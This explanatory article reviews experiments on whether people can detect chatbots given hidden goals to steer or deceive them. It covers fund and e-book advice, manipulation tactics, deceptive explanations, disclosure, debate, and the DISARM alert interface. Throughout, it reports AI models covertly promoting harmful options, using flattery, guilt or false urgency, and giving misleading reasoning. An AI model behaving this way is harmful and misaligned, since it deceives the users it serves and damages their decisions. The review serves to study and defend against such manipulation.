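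In some ways, the players had an easier task than a real user. They knew that exactly one of the two chatbots was deceptive, and they could compare it with an honest one answering questions about the same events. Someone who asks a single chatbot about a mortgage does not know whether there is any deception to find. Even after a general warning that AI advisers may be dishonest, that person would be in a worse position than the players, who were right only 57% of the time.

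The results are more encouraging for users who ask only which option the chatbot seems to favour. The conversation may reveal this, but it would not tell them whether that option is a bad choice, because an honest adviser also favours some options over others.

### Obvious tactics and quiet ones

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters if a manipulative chatbot uses guilt, flattery or false urgency. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about either money or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. In the money scenarios, the harmful products included one that might not exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low initial price but an expensive subscription.

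The participants rated all four options, talked to one of three assistants for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. All three assistants ran on GPT-4o and had the participant's personality test results. One was neutral, another had a hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option, and the third had the same goal and a list of manipulation techniques from the psychological literature.

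In the money scenarios, about 60% of decisions shifted toward a harmful option after a conversation with either manipulative assistant. For the neutral assistant, Sabour and colleagues give 35.8% in their abstract but 28.3% in their results. In the emotional scenarios the figures were about 42% for the manipulative assistants and 12.8% for the neutral one. These shifts include moves from one harmful option to another, so not everyone counted had first chosen the good option. The manipulative assistants also led to fewer improvements, with about 5% of money decisions shifting toward the good option, compared with about 32% for the neutral assistant.

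The list of techniques did not increase the number of harmful shifts, but it may have made the assistant's hidden motive easier to notice. Sabour and colleagues asked participants for their overall impressions and counted those who said, unprompted, that the assistant had a hidden motive. In the money scenarios, nobody said this about the neutral assistant, 13.2% said it about the assistant with only a hidden goal, and 28.9% said it about the one that also had the list of techniques. In the emotional scenarios, the shares were 2.5%, 8.1% and 9.7%, and those differences could easily be chance. Each group had only about 39 people, so 13.2% is about five people.

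These figures are the closest in this research to real, unprompted suspicion. They suggest that, without being asked, people rarely accuse an honest assistant, and most don't accuse a dishonest one either.

Akbulut and colleagues found a similar gap between tactics and results in nine much larger studies for Google DeepMind, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some then read one-sided cards, while others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in some conversations, and in others gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

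In the policy conversations, an automated judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies when the researchers asked for them and 8.8% when they did not. The extra tactics made little difference to how many people changed sides on policy or investment. The table shows what share of the people who initially leaned against the promoted side switched to it.

| Topic | One-sided cards | Model with a hidden goal only | Model with a hidden goal and tactics |
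|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Health was the exception, where the model did better than the cards only when it used the tactics. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views. The model may have used these appeals when someone was already resisting, or people may have found them off-putting.

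A user who watches for guilt trips and false urgency would therefore catch some clumsy manipulators but miss others that are just as effective. Even the assistant that Sabour and colleagues equipped with manipulation techniques mostly used pleasant ones. In the emotional scenarios, 46% of its replies tried to make the person feel good, and only 5% used a guilt trip.

Manipulative tactics are also hard to recognise in a transcript. Akbulut and colleagues gave laypeople written definitions and examples and asked them to label tactics in the model's replies. On a small set of deliberately difficult cases, the laypeople agreed with experts no more often than chance. The experts agreed only slightly with the automated judge. Part of the problem seems to be unclear boundaries, since it is often debatable whether a reply exaggerates a danger or just describes it.

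### Explanations that sound right

A chatbot can also mislead people by giving reasons. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 participants each rated the truth of 20 trivia statements or news headlines on a five-point scale. An AI then gave them feedback, some of it honest and some deceptive, and they could revise their ratings. Some participants saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also saw an explanation.

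A false verdict changed people's beliefs more when it came with an explanation. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones, possibly because honest explanations often confirm what people already think, which leaves less room for change. The deceptive explanations may also have been written more persuasively.

The experiment mainly measured belief, so it gives only indirect evidence about suspicion. People were less persuaded by explanations that were logically invalid, meaning that they did not support the verdict. Danry and colleagues therefore recommend teaching people to reason logically.

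That would help against careless deception, but a logically valid argument can still start from a false premise. Danry and colleagues imagine a chatbot that blames vaccine production for climate change. It names two processes that manufacturers use and falsely claims that these processes release large amounts of greenhouse gas. If the claim were true, the conclusion might well follow. To spot the false claim, the reader needs to know something about the processes, which skill in logic does not teach.

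MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a summary of the same experiment, reports that people who were confident in their own knowledge were sometimes more influenced by the misleading explanations.

### How users rate a chatbot that steers them

In these experiments, people mostly did not give manipulative chatbots bad ratings, though they might have done so if they disliked being steered, even without knowing what was wrong. The e-book shoppers rated their overall experience 4.16 out of 5 with both the neutral and the persuading chatbot, and 3.85 with the search engine. They were about equally confident that their book suited them, whichever version they used.

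Helpfulness ratings fell somewhat when the steering was heavier. In Sabour and colleagues' money scenarios, 97.5% of people found the neutral assistant helpful, compared with 86.8% for the one with a hidden goal and 78.9% for the one that also had techniques for steering people. In the emotional scenarios, the assistant with only a hidden goal was rated about as helpful as the neutral one (86.4% compared with 87.1%). People with a personal problem may be especially poor at noticing steering, since the harmful advice included letting their anger out or withdrawing, which can bring relief at first.

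Akbulut and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot's main priority had been to help them make the best decision for themselves. In the investment studies, participants leaned towards agreeing, with an average answer of 3.8 out of 5, although the researchers had told the model to promote one of the funds. In policy conversations, people rated the model slightly less balanced when it used manipulative tactics (3.5 instead of 3.7), but just as helpful.

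Ratings were much lower in the health studies, where people found the chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable. It was also least persuasive there. The researchers suspect that the model's safety training made its health conversations stiffer. If that is right, people may have resisted because the chatbot was dull, and a more engaging one with the same hidden goal could have been more successful.

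Users' ratings also matter because AI companies train models partly on them, which is one cause of sycophancy. If people rate conversations in which the AI steers them about as highly as honest ones, the company can't use those ratings to detect the steering or train the model to stop. For the same reason, a relative's satisfaction with a chatbot is weak evidence that its advice has been fair.

People gave all of these ratings in experiments, within minutes of the conversation. Someone who has acted on a chatbot's advice in their own life may judge it differently once they see the consequences.

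### How far the experiments apply to real advice

In all the experiments, researchers made the AI deceive or steer people, so the results show what tends to happen when a chatbot has a hidden goal, but not how often real chatbots have one. Akbulut and colleagues compared different instructions in conversations with simulated users. The model used manipulative tactics in 1.9% of replies when its only task was to help the user decide, 22.3% when it was told to promote one side, and 64.5% when it was also told to use such tactics. A user's risk therefore depends heavily on what the operator has told the model to do. If few operators give such instructions, most people who never suspect their chatbot of steering them will be right.

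The participants also differed from ordinary customers. The e-book shoppers earned $2 for a task that took about 11 minutes, which gave them little reason to examine every recommendation. They may have trusted a chatbot on a university's website more than one in a shop. But Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, who may be more suspicious than most.

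Participants in these experiments had little at stake. Shoppers were likely, at worst, to end up with a book they found dull, and the decisions that Sabour and colleagues studied were hypothetical. People might look harder for signs of steering when their savings are at risk, but they might also rely more on an adviser when a decision frightens them. These experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

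Participants had short conversations and did not return on later days. Repeated use could help users notice that a chatbot always recommends the same company, or it could build trust that makes them less watchful. In the emotional scenarios, participants moved toward harmful options somewhat more often as they worked through the three problems. This weakly suggests the second possibility, but the result was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

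Responses also differed by country on every topic Akbulut and colleagues studied, especially between India and the two Western countries, whereas the e-book shoppers were all American. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are no longer current, and newer models may be better at hiding a goal when an operator asks them to.

The experiments also cut people off from outside help. Salvi and colleagues asked shoppers not to look up the books online, and Akbulut and colleagues did not allow participants to leave the browser window. These restrictions help control the experiment, but they remove the kind of information that exposed many of the lies Park and Levine's students remembered. The low detection rates therefore describe what people notice immediately and on their own. A shopper who could read a few reviews, or ask a friend who had read both books, might have discovered much more.

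Few of these studies compared a steering chatbot with a fully honest one. The neutral chatbot in the e-book shop still put sponsored books first, and Akbulut and colleagues compared their steering chatbots with printed arguments. The false-alarm rate is therefore much less certain than the hit rate, and we can tell little from these experiments about how often more suspicious users would reject good advice.

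## Can a non-expert check advice in a field they do not know?

Participants in most of these experiments could not look anything up. Other people can, but they may not know enough to judge what they find. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. This novice has no opinion on the subject that they trust, and no time to train in it. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence they could still use:

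- the arguments that each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- assessments by people qualified to judge the experts, including degrees and licences
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' record of past answers

Goldman was writing about human experts, so applying the list to AI is an inference, and most of the list works less well there.

### Which evidence still works with a fluent AI

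Arguments are of limited help to a novice because experts rely on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot judge. Anyone can check exoteric statements, but these are rarely enough to establish the conclusion. A novice who can't follow the reasoning can still watch how a dispute goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them without being right. A chatbot replies quickly and smoothly whichever product its operator wants to sell, so its fluency is almost no evidence that its advice is good. Someone who consults only one chatbot also doesn't see how it responds to an opposing expert.

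An AI's closest equivalent to a credential is its score on professional exams, but the experiment in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* casts doubt on what those scores mean for users. The researchers gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used any source they liked. On their own, the models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using other sources. Newer models may draw out the facts better, but exams still give the model a complete description of the case, which a worried patient may not give. Exam scores also don't account for the operator's instructions, which were enough to make GPT-5 mini mislead savers about the index funds.

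Information about an adviser's interests is often easier for a novice to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. In that research, 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A chatbot's user can usually find out which company runs it, and sometimes how that company makes money, but this doesn't reveal which option the chatbot favours.

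Goldman thinks an adviser's past record may be the best evidence a novice can use. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have some special knowledge, and a novice can recognize this without having that knowledge. A novice can judge a mechanic in the same way, by whether the repairs work.

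Judging AI advice by its results only helps when the results arrive soon and are clear. A user could also test a chatbot on questions they already know the answers to. That would expose an inaccurate chatbot, but one with a hidden incentive would probably pass, because its instructions need only affect the answers that make somebody money.

### A conversation and a calculation

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two broad ways to choose between experts. You can assess the issue yourself, or you can assess the reliability of the people talking about it. Goldman and later philosophers chose the second approach because novices are so poorly equipped for the first. The paper argues for abandoning the problem altogether. But some decisions that seem to need expertise, such as choosing between index funds, depend on a small question that a novice can answer.

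In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, 63.7% of savers picked the better fund without advice. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised that share by 23.6 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by 29.3 points. The researchers also tested a chatbot presented as belonging to the saver's own bank, and human advisers who earned £2.50 if the saver chose the fund they promoted.

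| Adviser | Savers choosing the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Savers choosing the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay human adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Savers with the bank's chatbot knew that another participant might profit from their choice, but not which fund would produce that profit. They followed the advice just as closely as savers with the neutral chatbot. The chatbots clearly swayed more people than the lay advisers did. Their advantage over professionals is much less certain, because only 200 savers met a professional, and when the advice was bad, the difference could easily be due to chance.

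Bad advice also misled many savers who seemed to understand the decision. Among those who paid in at least 67 units, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. These savers scored higher on financial literacy on average, but Greubel and colleagues suspect that many simply picked the fund with the lower management fee, which happened to be the right choice for large payments. People who choose correctly for a poor reason may be easy to talk out of their choice. Among savers who paid in less, only 28.1% chose correctly without advice, and good advice helped them a great deal.

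The chatbots mentioned the fees, which were the right subject to discuss, in 90.8% of the conversations, somewhat more often than the human advisers did. But a chatbot can use true statements about the fees to argue for either fund.

A short calculation settles the matter. Call the regular payment *x*, the fee on each purchase *b*, and the share that the fund takes at the end *a*. Each payment then leaves (*x* − *b*)(1 − *a*), multiplied by whatever the index returns. The return multiplies both funds' results by the same number, so it cannot change which is larger. If fund A has the lower purchase fee and fund B the lower final fee, they are equally good when the payment is

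*x* = [*b*_B(1 − *a*_B) − *b*_A(1 − *a*_A)] / (*a*_A − *a*_B)

Fund A is better for smaller payments and fund B for larger ones.

Suppose fund A charges 1 per purchase and 2% at the end, while fund B charges 2 per purchase and 1% at the end. The break-even payment is (2 × 0.99 − 1 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01) = 100.

| Regular payment | Left in fund A, before returns | Left in fund B, before returns |
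|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48.02 | 47.52 |
| 100 | 97.02 | 97.02 |
| 200 | 195.02 | 196.02 |

Greubel and colleagues mention an even simpler check, which is to convert the purchase fee to a percentage of the payment and add it to the final fee. This gives 4% for fund A and 5% for fund B on a payment of 50, and 2.5% for A and 2% for B on a payment of 200. The shortcut slightly overstates the total cost, because the final fee doesn't apply to money already spent on the purchase fee. It always ranks the funds correctly if the product of the two fees is the same for both funds, as it is here. Otherwise it can rank them incorrectly near the break-even point.

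An adviser's charm doesn't change these figures, and a saver can check them without judging whether the adviser is honest. The saver does need to know which calculation to do. A chatbot can help by writing it out, and the saver can then redo the arithmetic using the fees in the funds' own documents.

The calculation leaves out taxes, trading costs and platform charges, which also differ between real funds, and it is not enough to choose between two funds that track different indexes. It also compares only the funds already under consideration, so the user could still miss a cheaper one that the chatbot never mentioned.

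### Judging advice in medicine, finance and law

Most questions have no such formula, so people have to judge the advice by reading it. Researchers have tested this in three fields, although several of the experiments measured something slightly different from whether people can tell good advice from bad.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing this in medicine, in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 questions that patients had posted on an online health platform. Four doctors rated the answers, and 44% counted as low accuracy, meaning roughly that most of the verdicts were "maybe" or "no". Members of the public then read a mixture of these answers and replies from real doctors, without knowing which was which.

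Participants judged 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the inaccurate ones, and 81% of the doctors' replies. They had some ability to tell accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones, but they still accepted most of the inaccurate ones. They were also about as willing to follow the inaccurate AI advice as the doctors' advice.

The low ratings for doctors' replies are weaker evidence of poor advice than they seem. The replies came from a busy forum, and some were terse or garbled. Readers found the AI's answers easier to understand and may have taken clarity as a sign of accuracy. Doctors who rated both sets without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy either. The experiment also used GPT-3, an old model by the field's standards. Today's models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be no easier for readers to spot.

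People may also look for the wrong things in medical advice. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) showed people in urban India transcripts of chatbot consultations and asked for their reactions. Many expected a consultation to end in treatment, and judged a chatbot by whether it talked like their own doctor. One participant dismissed a recommendation to rest because people can do that on their own. Another wrongly said that antibiotics would help even with a viral illness. This was a small exploratory study of imagined cases, but it suggests that judging advice by how satisfying it seems is unreliable, because the correct advice is sometimes to do nothing. A chatbot designed to sell something is unlikely to give that advice.

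In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell a better financial adviser from a worse one. Each participant played an investor with particular needs, such as steady dividends. An AI adviser asked about those needs, then discussed four companies' shares, one at a time. Participants ranked the shares, and the researchers compared each ranking with an expert's, using a correlation from −1 (exact reverse) to 1 (perfect match).

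The average correlation was 0.11 with an adviser that ignored the investor's needs and 0.31 with one that took them into account. Participants rated the two almost identically on trust, usefulness and whether the adviser understood them, but noticed that the better adviser provided more of the information they needed.

Results were worst when the adviser had misunderstood the investor. The correlation then fell to −0.23, so people would have done better choosing at random. Some misunderstandings began with the participants, who confused growth shares with value shares or gave contradictory answers. A novice's own mistakes can therefore make the advice worse, and the novice will have trouble noticing because they don't know they made them.

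Takayanagi and colleagues also compared two adviser personalities. The cheerful, outgoing adviser produced a correlation of 0.12, and the careful, more anxious one 0.26. Participants were still more willing to use the cheerful one again (5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.9), though it emphasized an investment's attractions and passed over serious drawbacks. They were also more satisfied with it, according to the abstract, but that difference could be due to chance. The difference in advice quality is uncertain too, because only 31 people took part in this comparison and the advisers ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model even at the time.

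Users' satisfaction sometimes reflects the quality of the advice. Savers in the index-fund experiment rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. That difference of a third of a point could help a company that compares thousands of ratings, but not a saver who has a single conversation and nothing to compare it with.

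The legal evidence is less direct. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, collected advice on 18 British legal problems from lawyers and from ChatGPT. When people did not know the source, they were slightly more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice (7.2 out of 9, compared with 6.7 for the lawyers' advice). A repeat with new participants gave a similar result. In another experiment, people could tell ChatGPT's advice from the lawyers' better than chance. The researchers did not measure whose advice was better, so preferring ChatGPT's was not necessarily a mistake.

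One of the cases shows how a layperson might check. Somebody asked about a ticket their father had received under section 5(1)(a) of "the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted the name and explained what this law prohibited. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, under which the father could face a fine of up to £1,000. A reader with no legal training could have searched for a law with the name given in the question. Schneiders and colleagues also mention the American case of Mata v. Avianca, in which a lawyer relied on precedents that an AI had invented. Almost anyone can check whether a precedent exists, even if they can't judge what it implies.

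Such checks catch invented laws and cases, but not a relevant statute that the chatbot left out.

### Second opinions

Someone who can't judge the advice may ask another adviser. Goldman shows that a second opinion can be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on how the second adviser reached it.

Suppose a user thinks some advice has a 50% chance of being right, and an adviser endorses right advice 80% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. The adviser's approval raises that chance to 80%. If a second, equally reliable adviser independently approves the advice too, the chance rises to 94%. If the second adviser simply repeats the first, the chance stays at 80%, no matter how many others do the same.

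A second adviser's approval adds evidence if they are more likely to agree with the first adviser when the first is right than when the first is wrong, even if the two are not completely independent. If the first adviser has an 80% chance of being right, and the second agrees with 90% of the first's correct endorsements and 60% of the mistaken ones, approval from both raises the chance to about 86%. That is well below what two independent opinions would give. Goldman applies the same reasoning to large groups, where a few experts who worked separately can outweigh a crowd who all follow one leader.

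A human professional is usually more independent than another chatbot, but perhaps less so if the client has already spoken to an AI. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment in which patients could use a chatbot before seeing a doctor. The chatbot, rather than the patient, usually brought up medication or tests, and its stance on medication differed sharply from its stance on tests. The researchers conclude that the chatbot shaped what patients brought to the consultation. The doctor can still disagree, but a patient who asks about one drug may get an opinion on that drug when they needed the doctor to start again from the symptoms.

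Second opinions also take time and money, and shopping around doesn't by itself make advisers honest. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) tested this in an experiment where 936 participants traded as buyers and sellers, and only the sellers knew what a buyer needed. When sellers competed for buyers, prices fell, but buyers were no more likely to get the right treatment unless sellers were also liable for providing one that worked. Liability had a large effect, while letting buyers verify which treatment they had received had little. The sellers were people in a laboratory, and competition is not quite the same as a second diagnosis, but the result is a reason not to assume that competition between chatbots will make their advice honest.

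### Advisers who disagree

A novice may learn more from two advisers who argue with each other than from two who agree. AI researchers have turned this idea into a method called debate, in which two models defend opposite answers and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. An early experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), used questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor any arguments.

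The judges in that experiment could see which of the debaters' quotations from the story were genuine. They could therefore check part of the dispute themselves, which made that part exoteric in Goldman's sense. A homeowner who gets conflicting advice about refinancing has no one to mark which quotations are genuine.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge contested claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People were more accurate after hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides than after talking to one adviser, and the benefit was larger for those whose views were already close to the scientific mainstream. Debate seems to help non-experts, but ordinary users almost never hear an opposing adviser when, for example, a chatbot promotes a fund.

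Debate also guarantees that someone is arguing for the right answer, and that the sides are evenly matched. In *Deception chess*, LordWilmgaddark proposed a harsher test on Chess.com. An inexperienced player faces a medium-strength chess program and gets advice from three stronger players, two of whom secretly want the player to lose. The player can question all three but does not know whom to believe.

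Volunteers have played two such games, with opposite results. The player won the first. The dishonest advisers had suggested good moves for much of the game to earn the player's trust, but found few chances to exploit it. At one point the honest adviser recommended a bad queen move, and a dishonest one talked the player out of it. Later the honest adviser proposed a strong sacrifice, which everyone rejected because it looked like a trap. By the end, the player was 70% confident that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one.

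The player in the second game was new to chess, and the advisers were much stronger. The honest adviser warned that capturing a rook would be a terrible blunder, but time was running short, and the player took the rook and soon lost the game. Afterwards, the player was sure who one of the liars was and, on learning that there were two, correctly named the other with 90% confidence.

The player who misjudged the advisers won, while the one who judged them correctly lost. Two games are weak evidence, and the loser was also confused by chess notation and short of time. But the results are consistent with the idea that noticing a dishonest adviser is different from making a good decision. A player who knows who is lying still has to find a good move, perhaps among several suggestions from an honest adviser who makes mistakes.

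The size of the skill gap may matter a lot. In the first game, the player could follow a specific line of moves and see where it led. In the second, the advisers could explain only a move or two ahead and otherwise relied on general principles, which the liars could cite just as easily. One participant in the discussion of the games expects debate to fail for this reason once the skill gap is large enough. Another thought that honest advisers would benefit from giving details, because invented details are more likely to produce a contradiction. That is much more plausible if the player can follow the details.

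### When a second AI is no check

The cheapest second opinion is another chatbot. Whether it is worth anything depends on what was wrong with the first.

If an operator's instructions caused the bad advice, a user can check it with almost any chatbot that lacks those instructions, including one that runs on the same model. A saver who took the two fee schedules from the bank's chatbot to a neutral copy of GPT-5 mini would very probably have learned which fund was better. Switching brands does not protect the user if the new chatbot's operator has a similar incentive, since all five companies' models in the e-book experiment promoted sponsored titles when told to. Two shopping assistants whose operators earn commission from the same publisher can both recommend its books because of that commission.

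If the fault lies in how developers train models, a neutral chatbot may repeat it. A user who compared two of the chatbots in the St.Gallen research could have mistaken their shared bias toward expensive funds for confirmation. Goldman makes the same point about human experts, who often learn from the same teachers and share their field's biases. In this case, the user needs a source that did not come from a language model, such as the fund's fee document, a regulator's guide or a human adviser who charges by the hour.

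The user can also carry an error from one chatbot to the next. Someone who wrongly describes themselves as a cautious investor will get unsuitable advice from both. Pasting in the first chatbot's recommendation and asking whether it is sound encourages the second chatbot to agree, particularly if that chatbot is sycophantic. It would be better to give the second chatbot the original facts and ask for its own recommendation, and better still to ask what facts are missing.

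When two chatbots disagree, the user learns that the question is less settled than either made it sound. They may be able to trace the disagreement to something they can check, such as a fee or a date. If they can't, they are in the same position as Goldman's novice, and fluency would be a poor basis for choosing between the chatbots.

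## Do warnings, disclosures and automated alerts help?

Users who can't spot steering on their own might notice it if someone pointed it out. Disclosure means telling the user about an adviser's interests or tactics through a label, a warning or an explanation. Regulators have long required it of doctors, brokers and auditors, so most of the research concerns human advisers, and much of it is discouraging.

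### Human advisers who disclose a conflict

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure with a jar of coins. Participants guessed the jar's value and earned more for accurate guesses. Each received advice from someone with better information about the jar. Some advisers earned whatever the guesser earned, while others earned more when the guesser guessed too high. Some guessers paired with the second kind of adviser received a handwritten note disclosing the adviser's incentive.

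The guessers who read this note earned less than those who knew nothing about the conflict. Their advisers exaggerated more, and the guessers did not lower their estimates enough to make up for it. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found much the same when people estimated what houses in Pittsburgh had sold for.

Some advisers exaggerate after a conflict of interest is disclosed because they expect the listener to discount what they say. A smaller group holds back, fearing that obvious exaggeration will put the listener off. Disclosure can also ease an adviser's conscience, since participants judged it less unethical to mislead someone who had been told about the conflict.

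Cain, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a dissertation that shares its title with the 2005 article, explains why listeners correct too little for biased advice. Few clients know how far commissions distort advice, so they can't tell how much to allow for them. People also find it hard to ignore a number they have just seen or thought about. In one experiment, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and then guessed the year of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe. Their guesses drifted toward the sum, although they could see that it was irrelevant. Many patients also accept that conflicts of interest affect doctors in general, but few believe this of their own doctor.

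Disclosure can make advice more persuasive. Sah notes in *The paradox of disclosure* (2023) that people may read a disclosed interest as a sign of expertise. The chatbots in the e-book shop sometimes presented sponsorship as a mark of quality, which could encourage the same mistake.

People may also follow advice they distrust. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between two dice rolls for prizes. Roll A was worth more than twice as much as roll B on average, and about 92% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Some advisers got a roll of their own only if the chooser picked B. When these advisers recommended B, 52% of choosers complied if the adviser kept quiet about this incentive, and 81% complied if the adviser disclosed it. Choosers who read the disclosure trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to help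 the adviser.

*Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) traces part of this pressure to the fear of giving offence. If a doctor discloses payments from a drug company, a patient who refuses the company's drug seems to be calling the doctor corrupt. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments on the effect. People resisted bad advice better when an outside source secretly told them about the conflict of interest, when they decided in private, or when they had time to think first.

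Disclosure rules can also work by changing what advisers do. Medical Xpress' *Nothing to declare* (2014) reports research by Loewenstein and Sah in which advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest tended to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure made advice less biased where advisers saw putting clients first as the norm, but more biased where they saw self-interest as the norm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are more sceptical, arguing that experiments with encouraging results often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

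None of these experiments involved AI, and probably only some of their findings apply to it. Users can turn down a chatbot's advice without insulting anyone, and they usually decide alone and with time to think. Disclosure could still ease the conscience of the person who writes the chatbot's instructions, although the chatbot itself has none. Correcting for a bias of unknown size is just as hard when the advice comes from a chatbot, which may be why savers in the index-fund experiment followed the bank's chatbot as closely as a neutral one.

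### An alert inside the conversation

A label discloses that an adviser has an interest, but doesn't show how that interest has shaped a particular sentence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) introduces and tests an interface designed to show both. Each of the 488 American adults in the study discussed an everyday question with a chatbot that had a harmful hidden goal, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions.

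Participants first rated eight statements for truth, from 0 to 100, and then picked a question to discuss from topics they had rated low. The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had a list of 17 manipulative tactics, such as flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. It used at most one tactic per reply, dropped any tactic after three uses, and backed off when the participant resisted. Each participant sent between seven and ten messages and then rated the statement again.

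The researchers randomly assigned 238 participants to use DISARM and the other 250 to use an ordinary chat window. The DISARM group's chat looked ordinary until the chatbot's third reply, when a notice appeared in the middle of the screen. It warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in that reply: emotional, cognitive or social. Small tags also appeared under any earlier replies that had used a manipulative tactic.

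After a short tutorial, participants chose how much more to read. Clicking a tagged reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed the tactic's name, how it might work on the reader, and the hidden incentive behind it. A summary styled like a nutrition label counted the tactics used so far and described what a healthier assistant would have done.

Without DISARM, participants moved 15.3 points toward the belief the chatbot was promoting; with it, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Allowing for differences between topics, the data are compatible with a reduction of roughly 8 to 16 points, so the benefit is unlikely to be due to chance.

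The alerts changed people's views of the chatbot's intentions more than their plans to act on its advice. Average agreement that the chatbot had good intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, a drop of 0.84 standard deviations, while intention to act on the advice fell by only 0.52 standard deviations. Some people apparently concluded that the chatbot was acting in bad faith but still planned to use some of its advice. That can be sensible, because a manipulative adviser may also say useful things, but it means that a fall in trust overstates how much protection an alert gives.

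The alerts prevented most of the change in participants' beliefs without making them less confident. Participants' confidence in their own ratings rose by about 11 points in both groups.

Few users confronted the chatbot, even with the alerts on screen. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages that the DISARM group sent. About 40% contained no resistance, 28% disputed the content of the advice, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. Only about 1% asked for sources or proof. Users who more often went along with the chatbot also moved further toward its goal, but they may simply have been easier to persuade.

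The experiment has two weaknesses that matter to anyone who wants to copy the interface. The explanations named the chatbot's hidden goal, so some participants may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted and adjusted their ratings. Every participant also talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether people would reject good, honest advice if the same alerts appeared beside it by mistake.

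### Where the alerts came from

Before each reply, the chatbot in DISARM wrote a plan stating which tactic and incentive it would use. The interface took its alerts from that plan, so it did not have to detect anything. Smith and colleagues chose this design to test whether accurate alerts help people before tackling the problem of producing them. A relative, a bank or a maker of independent safety software would have only the text of the conversation.

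The researchers also tried to work from the text. Two of them independently labelled 100 of the chatbot's replies, and a language model labelled them too. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that removes the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Suppose two people each flag half of the replies. They would agree on 50% of replies by chance. If they actually agree on 70%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.40.

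The correction matters most when one label is very common. Two people who each flag 90% of replies at random would agree on 82% of them. If two real raters who each flag 90% agree on 85%, kappa is only about 0.17.

The two researchers' agreement with each other, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.352 to 0.486, depending on what they were labelling. The model's agreement with them ranged from 0.010 to 0.106. If everyone had flagged half of the replies, the researchers would have agreed with each other on roughly 68% to 74% of them, and the model would have agreed with the researchers on roughly 51% to 55%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

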